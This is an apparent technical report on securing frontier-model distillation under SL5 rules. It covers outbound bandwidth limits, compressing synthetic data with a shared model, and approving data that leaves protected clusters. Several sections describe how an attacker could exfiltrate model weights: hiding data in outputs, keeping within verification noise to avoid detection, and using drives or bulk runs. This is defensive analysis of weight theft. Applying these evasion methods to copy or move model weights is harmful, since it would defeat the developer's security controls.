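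Someone therefore has to decide whether the student is also a protected model. Under the SL5 draft, each organisation sets capability thresholds for the models it protects at that level, and lower-risk models run outside the enclaves. The developer should measure the finished student against the same thresholds as the teacher, without assuming that a small model falls below them. The tests should cover dangerous subjects that were absent from the training data, because Anthropic found that general reasoning carries over to them. They should also account for what the student could do if a thief trained it further.

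It makes sense to settle this before training begins. If the student is meant to run on customers' phones or laptops, strangers will have its weights from the day it is released. A student that turns out to be above the threshold can't be released that way, and the developer will have used protected computing power to train a model that has to stay inside the cluster.

Releasing the student gives away less than releasing the data in one respect. In the experiments at Hugging Face, the 235-billion-parameter teacher scored almost 10 points higher on AIME 2025 than a 30-billion-parameter one, yet their students ended at very similar levels. The researchers attribute this to the capacity gap between teacher and student. Someone who stole the larger teacher's outputs could try them on a bigger student. Someone who stole only the small student could still use it as a teacher, since small models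 can teach well, but would copy only the student's abilities and miss whatever else was in the training data from the frontier model.

### When co-location is impractical

Protected computing capacity is likely to be scarce at the highest security levels. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice at frontier AI organisations does not reach SL5. Thiergart and colleagues also find security gaps in commercial AI processors, and warn that new hardware security features take years to develop.

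Training an 8-billion-parameter student once on a trillion tokens would add roughly 40% to the operations the example cluster needs to generate those tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and generating text takes about two for each parameter the model uses for that token. The estimate assumes that the cluster's 2-trillion-parameter model uses 60 billion parameters at a time; DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion. Training should add less than 40% to machine time, because generation uses processors less efficiently.

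That might be acceptable for one student. It stops being practical when many teams want to train their own models on the same data, or when the synthetic text is only a small part of the student's training data. If the trillion synthetic tokens are a tenth of that data, the whole training run needs four times as many operations as generating them did, all on protected machines. The other nine trillion tokens also have to be brought into the cluster, and the SL5 draft requires developers to hold external data in a staging area and screen it for attacks.

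Allowing only approved code to run seriously hinders research. The draft bans interactive coding inside Weight Enclaves and requires developers to test and sign all code before it enters. Gao and colleagues found the faults in their method by changing one part at a time and retraining, and they chose a 3-billion-parameter model partly so that they could repeat the runs. If each change needed a two-day review, twenty changes would add 40 days to the training time. A developer can avoid much of this delay by working out the recipe elsewhere with open models, then bringing in a finished version. Co-location works poorly while the recipe is still changing, especially if the faults appear only with the protected teacher.

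The single-site requirement matters when the teacher and the spare processors are in different places. Under the draft, each Weight Enclave occupies one facility and has no direct network link to another enclave. Anything above the outbound limit has to travel between enclaves on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across several sites may be infeasible under this rule. Training an 8-billion-parameter student should fit in one facility, but a large pretraining run may not. Multi-teacher distillation also brings all the specialist models together, so teams that trained them in separate enclaves would first have to move the weights.

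Researchers also need to read samples of the data, because that is often how they discover that something has gone wrong. This takes little bandwidth. A person who reads 400 tokens a minute for eight hours gets through less than 1 MB, so even a hundred full-time readers would need under 80 MB a day. Programs can check the rest inside the cluster and send out summaries. Nagesh and colleagues' checks for empty answers, duplicates and repeated phrasing could all run this way.

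Inspecting the data inside the cluster is hard when researchers don't yet know what they are looking for. They want to write a quick script, look at the result and write another, but the ban on interactive coding prevents this. Outside specialists who judge the quality of medical or legal answers may also lack permission to enter the protected network. In those cases the developer has to let some of the data out, but a sample for inspection can be thousands of times smaller than the full dataset.

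## Reducing the data that has to leave

When a student model has to train outside the cluster, the developer can still reduce the bytes that cross the boundary by sending fewer samples and compressing the ones it sends. Uncompressed, a trillion tokens of text take up twice as much space as the example cluster's weights. With the best lossless method tested so far, they could take up less than a tenth as much.

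### Selecting samples inside the boundary

Programs inside the cluster can remove duplicates and, where a computer can check the answer, discard failed attempts. Discarding failures removes more text the more often the teacher model, which generates the data, fails. Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026), in *Compress-Distill*, had a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters answer about 311,000 questions and retry the ones it got wrong. They kept only correct solutions, which left 283,335 and lost about 9% of the questions. The teacher got 99% of simple arithmetic problems right but only 68% of a set of hard science questions. If the teacher can barely solve a problem and only one attempt in ten succeeds, discarding the failures removes 90% of the text.

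A developer can also generate several answers to each question and send only the best. The Redwood Research post suggests this for customer traffic, with the rejected answers stored inside the cluster for later inspection. Customers lose nothing because they want only one answer, but a student model might have learned from the others. In the OpenThoughts experiments, training a student on up to 16 answers to the same question worked about as well as training it on new questions, so a developer that sends one answer in 16 may be discarding useful data.

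Thiergart and colleagues suggest sending high-level experiment plans to the larger network, where less capable models would carry them out. The SYNTH recipe divides the work of producing training data in the same way.

### When to keep the reasoning

The SL5 draft's advice to discard a model's reasoning suits people who only want an answer, but it conflicts with distillation. To measure how much a student loses without the reasoning, Griot and colleagues trained students on the Qwen teacher's full traces, on traces that another model had shortened, and on final answers alone. Llama 70B cut the traces to an average of 14% of their length, and Ministral 14B cut them to 9%. The table shows average accuracy when the researchers trained an adapter on each student.

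| Student | Full traces | Shortened to 14% | Shortened to 9% | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 9 billion | 86.2% | 83.0% | 81.5% | 78.1% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 65.7% | 62.0% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| Qwen, 0.8 billion | 52.8% | 50.6% | 50.0% | 39.0% |

In the study, full traces gave the best results for every student and with both teachers. Shortening the traces lowered scores by two to five points, and dropping them lowered scores further. When the researchers updated all of the student's weights instead of an adapter, training on answers alone became unstable, and the 9-billion-parameter student fell to 55.0%. Most of the answers were single letters or numbers, so longer written answers might have taught the students more.

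The effect of shortening also depends on the subject. Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts*, rewrote traces at four levels, from trimming redundant words to replacing the whole argument with a fixed template. In mathematics, student models got worse with each step away from the original structure. On general knowledge and science questions, heavy rewriting worked at least as well as light rewriting, which the researchers attribute to removing noise.

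A developer can often keep the reasoning traces, because the datasets that most need them tend to be small. The full traces in Griot and colleagues' experiment come to roughly 2 GB, and the example post-training set fits within a day's allowance with its reasoning included. Stripping the traces from datasets this small would damage them unnecessarily. Size is a real problem for a pretraining set of a trillion tokens with reasoning, and there the developer should try lossless compression before stripping any traces.

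### Arithmetic coding with a shared model

If both sides of the boundary have a copy of the same language model, the sender can leave out whatever that model could have predicted. Greenblatt proposed this in the Redwood Research post. The shared model, which could be an open one, would be weaker than the protected model, and the developer would have to accept that someone might steal it.

The method, called arithmetic coding, starts with the interval from 0 to 1. The shared model divides the interval among all the possible first tokens, giving each a slice as wide as its probability. The coder keeps the slice that belongs to the actual token, divides that slice among the possible second tokens, and so on. At the end, the sender transmits a binary number inside the last slice. The receiver runs the same model and recovers each token in turn by finding which slice contains the number.

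Suppose the message is "Divide both sides", and the shared model gives its three tokens these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Cost | Slice kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide | 1/8 | 3 bits | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| both | 1/2 | 1 bit | 0.5 to 0.5625 |
| sides | 0.99 | 0.01 bits | 0.5 to 0.5619 |

A token takes −log₂ of its probability in bits, so a token that the model is almost sure of takes almost none. The total here is 4.01 bits. The sender has to use a whole number of bits, and the five bits 10000, which stand for 0.5, are enough to identify the last slice. As plain text, the same 17 characters take 136 bits. The rounding happens once per message, so it hardly matters for a long document.

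Over a long text, the average cost per token is the cross-entropy:

bits per token = average of −log₂ p(token | the tokens before it),

where p is the shared model's probability. This is the loss that developers already use to score language models, measured in bits. A better shared model therefore compresses better. *Information Capacity* (2025) notes that larger models predict more accurately but need more computation.

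Fabien Roger ran an early test for the Redwood Research post. He fine-tuned a large model from the open Pythia family on a set of answers to instructions, then trained a smaller one to imitate its outputs. With the smaller model as the shared model, the large model's text would compress to less than 1 bit per token. The large model always chose its most likely token, so its text was easier to predict than most synthetic data, which developers usually generate with some randomness. According to the post, this approach alone is unlikely to reach the 0.1 bits per token Greenblatt hoped for.

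One way to get closer would be to train the strong model to produce text that the weak model predicts well. That may be reasonable for chat, but it would push training data towards text the weak model could have produced anyway, which would remove some of the reason for using a strong teacher.

### How far real text compresses

The best measurements come from *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, the paper behind the blog post on text compression and model weights. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used Mistral-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, to compress real conversations with chatbots. They sorted the conversations into 50 topics and trained a separate adapter for each of ten topics. Mistral alone reached a compression ratio of 0.18, and the adapter for the matching topic lowered it to 0.09.

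They also built a router that chooses an adapter from the user's prompt alone. It chose the right one only 55% of the time but still reached 0.10, because even the wrong adapters averaged 0.13. A developer sending training data has the whole text in advance, so it could try several adapters and attach the best one's ID number.

Rinberg and colleagues calculate these ratios by dividing the compressed size by the number of bits the tokens would take if every entry in Mistral's vocabulary were equally likely, not by the size of the plain text. With 32,000 entries, that is log₂(32,000), or about 15 bits per token. Plain text takes about 32 bits per token, so a ratio of 0.10 means the text shrinks to about 4.5% of its original size. The table applies the measured ratios to the trillion-token run, assuming the run's text compresses as well as the text tested.

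| Method and text tested | Ratio | Bits per token | Size of a trillion tokens | Days at 50 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | – | 32 | 4 TB | 80 |
| Ordinary compressors such as gzip, chat | 0.36–0.49 | 5.4–7.3 | 0.67–0.92 TB | 13–18 |
| Mistral-7B alone, chat | 0.18 | 2.7 | 0.34 TB | 6.7 |
| Automatically chosen adapter, chat | 0.10 | 1.45 | 0.18 TB | 3.6 |
| Matching adapter, chat | 0.09 | 1.35 | 0.17 TB | 3.4 |
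| Automatically chosen adapter, Wikipedia | 0.148 | 2.2 | 0.28 TB | 5.5 |

At 1.45 bits per token, the volume ratio falls from 2 to 0.09, and the break-even token count rises from 500 billion to about 11 trillion. Even the 8 trillion synthetic tokens made for Trinity Large would be 1.45 TB, less than the example cluster's weights. The developer could deliver the trillion tokens in a week under a rate limit at which copying the weights would take 77 days instead of 3.5.

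Pretraining data may not compress as well as chat. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that text from language models is about twice as compressible as Wikipedia, but they compare chat compressed with adapters to Wikipedia compressed without them. Without adapters, the two have almost the same compression ratio (0.17 to 0.18). Adapters help much less on Wikipedia, perhaps because names and dates are hard to predict, and rewritten web pages may compress more like Wikipedia than like chat. But even at 0.224, the ratio for the least compressible of the 50 Wikipedia topics, a trillion tokens would take up 0.42 TB, about a fifth of the size of the weights.

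Some synthetic data should compress better. Claude Opus's solutions to competition mathematics problems had a compression ratio of 0.073 without any adapter. Rewritten web pages should also compress better if the original pages are already stored outside the cluster, although the experiments didn't test this. The shared model can use the original page as context when predicting the rewritten version, and the original will contain many of the same names and dates.

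Logits are much harder to shrink. The 12 sampled tokens that Samsung's researchers stored at each position come from 50 random draws. If each draw could be stored in 1.45 bits, like a token of chat, all 50 would take about 9 bytes instead of 36. Over a trillion positions, that is still 9 TB, more than four times the size of the weights.

### The work at each end

This method runs the shared model over all of the text twice, once inside the cluster to compress it and once outside to decompress it. *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* (Adams, Neubauer and colleagues, 2026) reports a speed of 181 kB a second on one A100, an NVIDIA processor from 2020. At that speed, compressing 4 TB takes about 6,100 processor-hours, or six hours on 1,000 processors.

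They used a model with only half a billion parameters, which shrank English text about sevenfold. The best practical figure for chat implies a 22-fold reduction. If compression time grows in proportion to model size, Mistral-7B, which is about 14 times larger, would need roughly 86,000 processor-hours, or three and a half days on 1,000 processors. That is about an eighth of the arithmetic operations the example cluster's own model needs to generate the text. The receiver then has to do the same amount of computation to decompress it.

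An ordinary compressor needs far less computing power. In the same study, the widely used zstd ran at 587 MB a second without a graphics processor and shrank the text threefold. At that speed, one machine could compress the whole 4 TB in about two hours. A threefold reduction may be enough for a run that is only slightly too large.

A harder problem is that the sender and receiver have to compute exactly the same probabilities. In the worked example, the sender transmitted 0.5, the lower edge of the slice for "Divide". If the receiver's copy of the model put that edge at 0.5000001, 0.5 would fall into the neighbouring slice, and the receiver would decode a different word. It would then predict the next token from the wrong text, so the rest of the decoded text would probably be wrong too.

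Such tiny differences are common even when both machines hold identical weights. Computers round the results of additions, so the order in which a processor adds numbers changes the last digits. That order can depend on the hardware, the software and how many texts the machine processes at once. Rinberg and colleagues point out that many earlier studies missed the problem because they compressed and decompressed on the same machine.

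*Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (Adler and Tang, 2026) proposes a partial solution called PMATIC. The sender and receiver round their probabilities to a common set of values, and the sender adds "helper bits" where the two might round differently. When Rinberg and colleagues tried it on 90 transcripts, it used 0.75 bits per token, against a theoretical minimum of 0.45. An extra 0.3 bits per token would add about 38 GB to the trillion-token run, which is manageable. However, PMATIC was too slow to finish in Adams and colleagues' tests. It also tolerates only small errors, up to about 0.02 in a logit, according to *A Model-Driven Lossless Compression Algorithm Resistant to Mismatch* (2026). That paper presents a more flexible method that compresses better than gzip.

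Rinberg and colleagues still call reliable decoding across different machines an open problem. It should be easier to manage for training data than for a public chatbot, because the developer controls both ends and can use the same processors, software and batch sizes at each. The developer can also compress each document separately and attach a checksum, a short code that reveals whether the decoded copy is correct. A decoding failure in a chatbot would give a customer a garbled answer, but if a few training documents fail, the developer can send them again by another method or drop them, which would hardly affect the student model.

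### Rewriting and yes-or-no questions

Rinberg and colleagues also tested methods that don't preserve the original text. In one, the model rewrites its own solution as briefly as possible while keeping enough information to infer the correct answer. On competition mathematics, this lowered the ratio from 0.073 to 0.039, or to 0.034 when they kept the most compressible of ten attempts. The rewritten solutions were about four times shorter, but the compressed size only halved, because rewriting removes phrases like "Step 1" and "Therefore" that the shared model predicts so well that they add almost nothing to the compressed size.

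Rewriting is less attractive for training data than the reduction in length suggests, because it changes what the student learns, and arithmetic coding already removes much of the same padding without changing the text. The researchers checked whether a model could still reach the right answer from the short version, which doesn't show that a student would learn as much from it. Griot and colleagues' results suggest it would learn somewhat less.

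The most extreme method is a version of the game Twenty Questions. Haiku, a small Claude model, attempts a problem and asks ten yes-or-no questions about its solution. Opus, a larger Claude model, answers them, and Haiku revises its solution. Opus can run its own copy of Haiku to work out the questions, so only the ten one-bit answers have to leave the cluster. Together they are between 0.0006 and 0.004 times the size of a full response from Opus, counted at about 17 bits per token because this test uses a larger vocabulary.

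Rinberg and colleagues report that the protocol recovered 23% to 72% of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones. The gap is the set of problems that Haiku first got wrong and a larger model got right, and a problem counts as recovered if Haiku solved it after asking its questions. But much of the gain didn't come from Opus. The researchers also had Haiku answer its own questions, which gave it the extra thinking time without outside help.

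| Test | Problems | Haiku answers its own questions | Opus answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| Number theory (MATH) | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% |

The highest figure, 72%, comes from only 12 problems. The paper is also inconsistent about whether Opus could see the correct answers during these tests. Recovery was lower on all eight tests in a variant where Opus relied on its own solution and a judge could stop the questions early.

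The protocol was designed to deliver single answers and is a poor fit for distillation. Haiku writes the text that comes out, so a student trained on it would mostly learn how Haiku reasons. A related method could be useful for training data, in which an outside model writes 16 solutions to each problem and sends them into the cluster, where the protected model picks the best. Each choice takes four bits, so the choices for a million problems would fit in 500 kB. Rinberg and colleagues tried something similar for chat and found that it made responses too long to be worthwhile. For training data, the longer text would come from the outside model and wouldn't count toward the outbound limit. The dataset could contain only solutions that the outside model could write, so this would work best for problems it sometimes solves but can't check.

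### Fewer bytes, the same capability

Lossless compression largely restores the size premise for text, because a trillion tokens can then leave without a limit high enough to let the weights out in a few days. It does nothing for the asset premise, because it also makes valuable outputs faster to steal. The 17 GB of solutions used to train DeepSeek's small models to reason would shrink to about 0.8 GB at 1.45 bits per token. Under a limit of 50 GB a day, a thief could take them in 22 minutes instead of eight hours.

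Lowering the limit to match would slow theft of the weights but not theft of the data. Suppose compression shrinks the text 22-fold and the developer makes the limit 22 times lower. Copying the weights would take 22 times longer, because weights are much harder to compress than text, but a thief could take the compressed dataset in the same time the uncompressed one took before. Rinberg and colleagues warn that attackers can use the same compression methods to get more proprietary information out per bit. A developer that compresses its training data therefore still needs a separate defence for that data.

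## Setting the outbound limit when bulk data must pass

Once a developer has made a generation run as small as it can, it has to decide how far the run may raise the outbound limit. That depends on how long a thief would need to copy the weights and how quickly the defenders would stop the theft. The time to copy the weights is

T = S ÷ (R × f),

where S is the size of the weights as an attacker could store them, R is the rate at which data may leave the cluster, and f is the share of that rate the attacker could use unnoticed.

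### The three terms

Weights can take up less space in storage than in use, so a developer should account for the smaller size. *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the reduction at a factor of two to ten. The calculations below still use the example cluster's 2 TB as S.

R has to cover all traffic across the boundary. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who compromises 10,000 servers and sends a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If every server had its own limit of 50 GB a day, all 2 TB of weights would leave in about six minutes. Traffic also has peaks, so a limit set at the average would delay ordinary work. A developer can allow short bursts and still cap the daily total, in which case R is that total.

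The share f is the hardest term to estimate. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt argues that an attacker probably couldn't use most of the customer traffic. Faking huge numbers of requests over a long period would be hard, and hiding data in real answers would tend to make them worse, which customers would notice. Nobody reads training data as it arrives, the way customers read answers, so this protection is weaker for a generation run unless the developer checks the data promptly.

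A developer can also lower f deliberately. Rinberg and colleagues have a trusted server re-run a random sample of the model's recorded requests with the same random seed and compare the results with the text that left. Small arithmetic differences between uncompromised machines cause occasional mismatches, and an attacker must stay within that variation to avoid detection. On a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the check held the hidden share below 0.5% of the traffic. For a 1 TB model with 1,000 GB of traffic a day, this extends the copying time from about one day to more than 200. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, find that evidence of a leak accumulates across responses, although some very slow leaks remain undetected after 250 responses.

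At a share f of 0.5%, copying the example cluster's weights would take 8,000 days. That estimate assumes that the checking server and the logs are sound and that the attacker has no other way to get data out, so it would be unwise to choose a limit on that basis alone. Setting f to 1 gives the shortest copying time the limit allows, which holds even if every monitor fails. The copying times below use f = 1 unless otherwise noted.

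### How long the defenders need

Rinberg and colleagues divide model thefts by speed. A fast theft finishes before anyone can intervene. An intermediate one takes days or weeks, which gives a response team a chance to stop it. A slow one takes months or years, and by then the model may no longer be worth having.

An outbound limit is mainly useful for turning a fast theft into an intermediate one. At 40 days, theft of the example cluster's weights is in the intermediate range. Reaching the slow range with the limit alone requires very low rates. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calculates that a model with 70 billion parameters would take over three years to leave at 5 kilobits a second. At that rate, the example cluster's weights would take about a century, but its trillion tokens of text would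 take about two centuries.

Slowing theft of the weights also protects a commercial lead better than it protects against misuse. A competitor has little use for a three-year-old model, but a model that could help someone build a weapon when it was new can probably still do so three years later.

Because a thief can trade speed for stealth, the time the defenders need depends on how much of the line the theft fills. Let D(f) be the detection time, counted from the start of a theft that uses share f until the defenders have stopped it. The limit works only if copying takes longer than D(f) whatever share the thief chooses:

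R < S ÷ (f × D(f)) for every f.

Suppose the example cluster's defenders need 2 days to stop a theft that uses the whole outbound limit, and 30 days to stop one that uses a tenth of it. Stopping the first in time allows a limit of up to 1,000 GB a day, but stopping the second allows only 667 GB, so the limit can be no higher than 667 GB a day. At that limit, the thief would send the last byte just as the defenders acted, so the real limit should be several times lower in case the estimate of D is wrong.

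The developer can measure D on its own systems. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues reproduces a US government control that calls for regular exfiltration tests. Testers could send dummy files out at several speeds without warning the monitoring team and record how long each transfer ran before someone stopped it.

They should repeat the tests during a bulk run, because heavy legitimate traffic makes a theft harder to spot. If the cluster normally sends 36 GB a day and a thief adds 10 GB, traffic rises by 28%. During a run that sends another 200 GB a day, the same theft adds only 4%. The run raises R and probably lengthens D, and both changes reduce the developer's safety margin. But the developer knows the size of the run in advance, so it can compare the number of bytes it expected to send with the number that left.

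### Adding a run to the example cluster

The example cluster can ordinarily send out 50 GB a day, so copying its weights would take 40 days. If it also has to send a trillion tokens of text, or 4 TB, over 20 days, that adds 200 GB a day. The limit rises to 250 GB a day, and the copying time falls to 8 days. Compressing the text with a shared model would reduce it to about 0.2 TB, including a little room for error correction. The text would then add only 10 GB a day, for a limit of 60 GB, and copying the weights would take about 33 days.

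The table gives the results for other delivery times.

| Days allowed for delivery | Limit, plain text | Time to copy the weights | Limit, compressed text | Time to copy the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 621 GB a day | 3.2 days | 79 GB a day | 25 days |
| 20 | 250 GB a day | 8 days | 60 GB a day | 33 days |
| 80 | 100 GB a day | 20 days | 53 GB a day | 38 days |
| 200 | 70 GB a day | 29 days | 51 GB a day | 39 days |

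With plain text, patience is worth a great deal. With compressed text, there is little to gain from waiting longer than 20 days.

A slow delivery may also delay training less than it seems to, because the cluster can send each part of the run as soon as the model has written it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, put the output of DeepSeek-R1 at around 10,000 tokens a second per processor, or lower. At that speed, 72 processors need 16 days to write a trillion tokens. If the developer uses only 72, sending the text over 20 days delays the student's training by less than a week. With ten times as many processors, the delay would be more than two weeks.

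Compression may even make it unnecessary to raise the limit. If ordinary traffic uses 36 GB a day, the cluster has 14 GB a day to spare, and 0.2 TB could leave in about two weeks. Using the spare capacity doesn't shorten the 40 days, because that figure already assumes that a thief can use the entire allowance. The developer should consider an exception to the limit only if this option won't work.

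### Limits on the rate and on the total

A rate limit delays a thief, but the delay is the same however long the cluster runs. At 50 GB a day, about 18 TB leaves in a year, nine times the size of the weights. A thief who stayed hidden and used a ninth of that traffic would have a full copy by the end of the year.

A limit on the total data sent out over the model's life could stop even that thief, without any monitoring. The Redwood Research post describes this as the most extreme form of the proposal. The total has to be smaller than S, so the example cluster could send less than 2 TB before the developer retired the model, which over one year averages 5.5 GB a day. A single trillion-token run sent as plain text would be twice the total.

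With compression, a total limit becomes conceivable for a cluster that serves only the developer's staff. The run takes up 0.2 TB. A thousand staff who together receive 36 GB a day would account for 13 TB a year as plain text, or 0.6 TB if their text compresses as well as chat does. The total of 0.8 TB is well under the weights' 2 TB, but a second year of use, or a thief who could store the weights in half the space, would remove most or all of that margin. A large public service has no such margin, since it can send out more text each day than the size of its weights.

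Once the cluster reaches a total limit on outbound data, nothing more can leave, including results that people are waiting for, and the developer will be under pressure to raise the limit. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt the work could do so by using up the total.

Greenblatt suggests another obstacle to gradual theft. A developer could combine it with either kind of limit. Some changes to a model's weights, such as reordering its neurons, leave its answers unchanged. If the developer regularly reorders the neurons, pieces that a thief copied in March won't fit with pieces copied in April. The thief then has to undo each reordering inside the cluster without being noticed, or use much more bandwidth.

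### Four ways to let a bulk run out

Some runs won't fit under the existing limit, perhaps because they include logits or because the developer can't yet rely on decoding compressed text correctly. The table compares four ways to get 4 TB out of the example cluster. It assumes an attacker who controls the machines that generate the data and can therefore replace it.

| Method | What the attacker could take | How misuse would show | Delay |
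|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent limit of 250 GB a day | A full copy in 8 days, at any time | Heavy traffic when no run is due | None beyond the 20 days of sending |
| The same limit for 20 days only | A full copy in 8 days, during the run | Training data missing at the other end | Approval of each run |
| A separate allowance for the job, in batches of 200 GB | A tenth of the weights in each unchecked batch | A batch that fails its check | Approval, plus a check of each batch |
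| Encrypted drives | Two full copies in a 4 TB shipment | Inspection of the drives | Approval, inspection and transport |

**A permanently higher limit** is the easiest option to run, but it lets the most data out. A developer that does one such run a year needs the extra capacity for 20 days and leaves it open for the other 345. Over the year, 91 TB could leave the cluster, equal to about 46 copies of the weights. Other teams will probably find uses for the spare capacity, which would make a theft harder to detect and the limit harder to lower.

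**A temporary limit** closes the gap between runs, provided that it ends. Anthropic's rules for access to its model weights could also govern a higher outbound limit. An employee who needs access has to authenticate with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. These rules matter because exceptions tend to accumulate, and Anthropic's 2025 report lists reducing exceptions and bypasses to its controls among the work still to do.

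A temporary limit is hard to combine with the slow outbound cable that Greenblatt proposed. A cable that can carry 250 GB a day during a run can also do so the day after, and only a setting would prevent it. The developer could instead connect a second cable for the run and have someone unplug it at the end. If there are ten runs a year, though, the higher limit applies for 200 days, so making it temporary has little advantage over making it permanent.

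**An allowance for each job** limits the total sent as well as the rate. The developer calculates the run's size from its token count and format, and a separate counter lets that many bytes through and then blocks the rest. Ordinary traffic keeps its own limit of 50 GB a day. A single allowance of 4 TB could still carry two copies of the weights, so the developer should split the run into batches much smaller than S and release each one only after someone has confirmed, from outside the generating machines, that the previous batch contained the expected data.

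If each 200 GB batch takes a day to send and a day to check, the 4 TB run takes 40 days. Sending each batch while the developer checks the previous one shortens the run to 21 days, but an attacker could then get 400 GB out before the first check failed. That is a fifth of the weights and unlikely to be of much use. A quick check won't catch an attacker who hides a little data in every batch, so the content review has to address that. If the developer can hold the hidden share to 0.5%, the whole run would carry at most 20 GB of stolen data, or 1% of the weights.

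Records of what left the cluster would help a later investigation. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting devices on every cable to compute a hash, or short fingerprint, of all the data that passes. An auditor can later demand the original data and check that it matches the fingerprint. The proposal is meant for auditing a data centre's owner, but a developer could also use it to check whether a batch that left matched what the generating machines had recorded. Fingerprinting can't bring back data that has left, so it doesn't replace the check before the next batch.

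The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires **encrypted physical media** for transfers above an enclave's outbound limit, mainly those between enclaves. The network limit can then stay at 50 GB a day. At a gigabyte a second, the cluster could write 4 TB to drives in just over an hour. A courier who delivered them in two days would be moving data 40 times as fast as the network limit allows. The draft mentions, as a speculative example, a training run spread over several sites that exchange drives every day.

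Encryption protects the data if someone steals the drive in transit, but it doesn't stop an attacker who controls the machine that writes the drive from putting the weights on it. Once the recipient decrypts that drive on an ordinary networked computer, the weights are outside the boundary and nothing limits where they go next. All of the weights leave at once, and an outbound limit is meant to prevent this kind of fast theft.

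Physical transfer also conflicts with Greenblatt's plan. He wanted nothing to leave the data centre except staff, whom guards would search thoroughly, and he counted it as a big win if attackers had to smuggle data out. Regular shipments of drives give attackers an approved route. To make the method safe, the developer needs a separate machine inside the boundary to inspect each drive before it leaves, and the recipient should open the drive on an isolated machine. The SL5 draft already requires two people to authorise critical operations on protected models, and a developer could apply the same rule to releasing a drive.

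For a run that has to leave as plain text, granting the allowance in small batches seems the best of the four options. Only this option stops a theft partway without relying on someone noticing unusual traffic, and with overlapping checks it adds about a day. Drives make sense for much larger transfers, such as the 192 TB of sampled logits for a trillion tokens, which would take almost a thousand 200 GB batches. The developer would have to inspect the drives as carefully as the batches.

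### Published figures

Neither Anthropic nor any other AI developer appears to have published its outbound limit, and the SL5 draft lists "specific bandwidth thresholds" among its open questions.

The closest published figures come from Sarbakysh and Moskvin, who studied limits on traffic between machines inside a data centre for a different purpose. Such limits could help a developer prove to a government that it isn't training a large new model, because training needs far more of this traffic than answering requests does. They suggest a threshold of 1 to 10 megabits a second, and found that a hard limit of 1 megabyte a second would stop their test training runs from finishing in a reasonable time.

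A limit of 1 megabyte a second at the example cluster's outer boundary would allow 86 GB out a day, and copying the weights would take 23 days. At the suggested range of 1 to 10 megabits a second, copying them would take from 185 days down to 19. These figures are close to those for the example cluster only by coincidence. Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose the limits to separate two kinds of work and applied them to the links between individual machines, so the total for a large cluster would be far higher.

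Two of their practical findings do apply here. First, their permitted workload broke the limit while the machines loaded the model at the start, then stayed well below it. A bulk run creates the same problem, because one legitimate transfer can be far larger than the traffic the limit was designed for. Second, their monitoring system averaged traffic over five minutes, but the link between their two test machines could carry 100 gigabits a second, fast enough to move 2 TB in under three minutes. On a link like that, an alarm could sound after the weights had gone, so the developer needs a cap that physically slows the traffic.

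## Approving and guarding data that leaves the cluster

The example post-training set, a million samples in 40 GB of text, can leave the example cluster in 19 hours without exceeding the limit. A byte counter can't protect it, because the developer wants those bytes to leave. The developer has to protect the set by checking its contents before it leaves and storing it securely afterwards.

The checks also have to look for data an attacker has hidden in the set. Even if re-running a sample of requests limited hidden data to 0.5% of the traffic, as in Rinberg and colleagues' test, the set could still carry 200 MB of it. An attacker would need 10,000 such sets to smuggle out the weights, but a single set could hold the source code of a training system or years of research notes.

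### How governments move data to a less secret network

Defence and intelligence agencies have long had to send some files from a secret network to a less secret one. They do this through a guarded gateway called a cross-domain solution. The Australian Signals Directorate's primer *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2025) describes a gateway that blocks everything by default and passes only data that fits a policy written in advance. The gateway filters the data, converts it to a standard form, keeps an audit trail, and closes the channel if a part fails.

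ASD's *Data transfers* (2026) sets out the rules for exports from Australia's SECRET and TOP SECRET systems:

1. A trusted reviewer examines the data, authorises its release and signs it digitally. The chief information security officer decides who can be a reviewer, and may approve a software service as well as a person.
2. Before a manual export, staff validate the signature and search all the text for keywords.
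3. Data that fails a check stays in quarantine until someone has reviewed it.
4. A log records every transfer, ideally with who authorised it, what moved, where, when, why and how. Staff verify the whole log at least once a month.

A developer could adopt most of this for training data, but it should verify the log after every batch, because the example set would have left the cluster long before a monthly check.

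The UK's National Cyber Security Centre revised its advice in May 2026. Its *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) describes cross-domain work as a way to understand the risks in each data flow, and warns against relying on a single appliance between two networks. In the United States, the NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* writes the standards for systems that protect classified information, including those for filtering. Slides from CSIAC (2024), a US Defense Department information centre, list version 4.1 of the office's design requirements, dated July 2022.

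Fixed formats are the easiest safeguard to adopt. ASD advises allowing few data types, because confidence in the checks falls as the data becomes more complex. A training set can be simple, with a prompt, a reasoning trace and an answer in plain text in each record. A program at the boundary can read each record and write a new one with only those three fields. This removes invisible characters, comments and anything else an attacker has attached to the original file.

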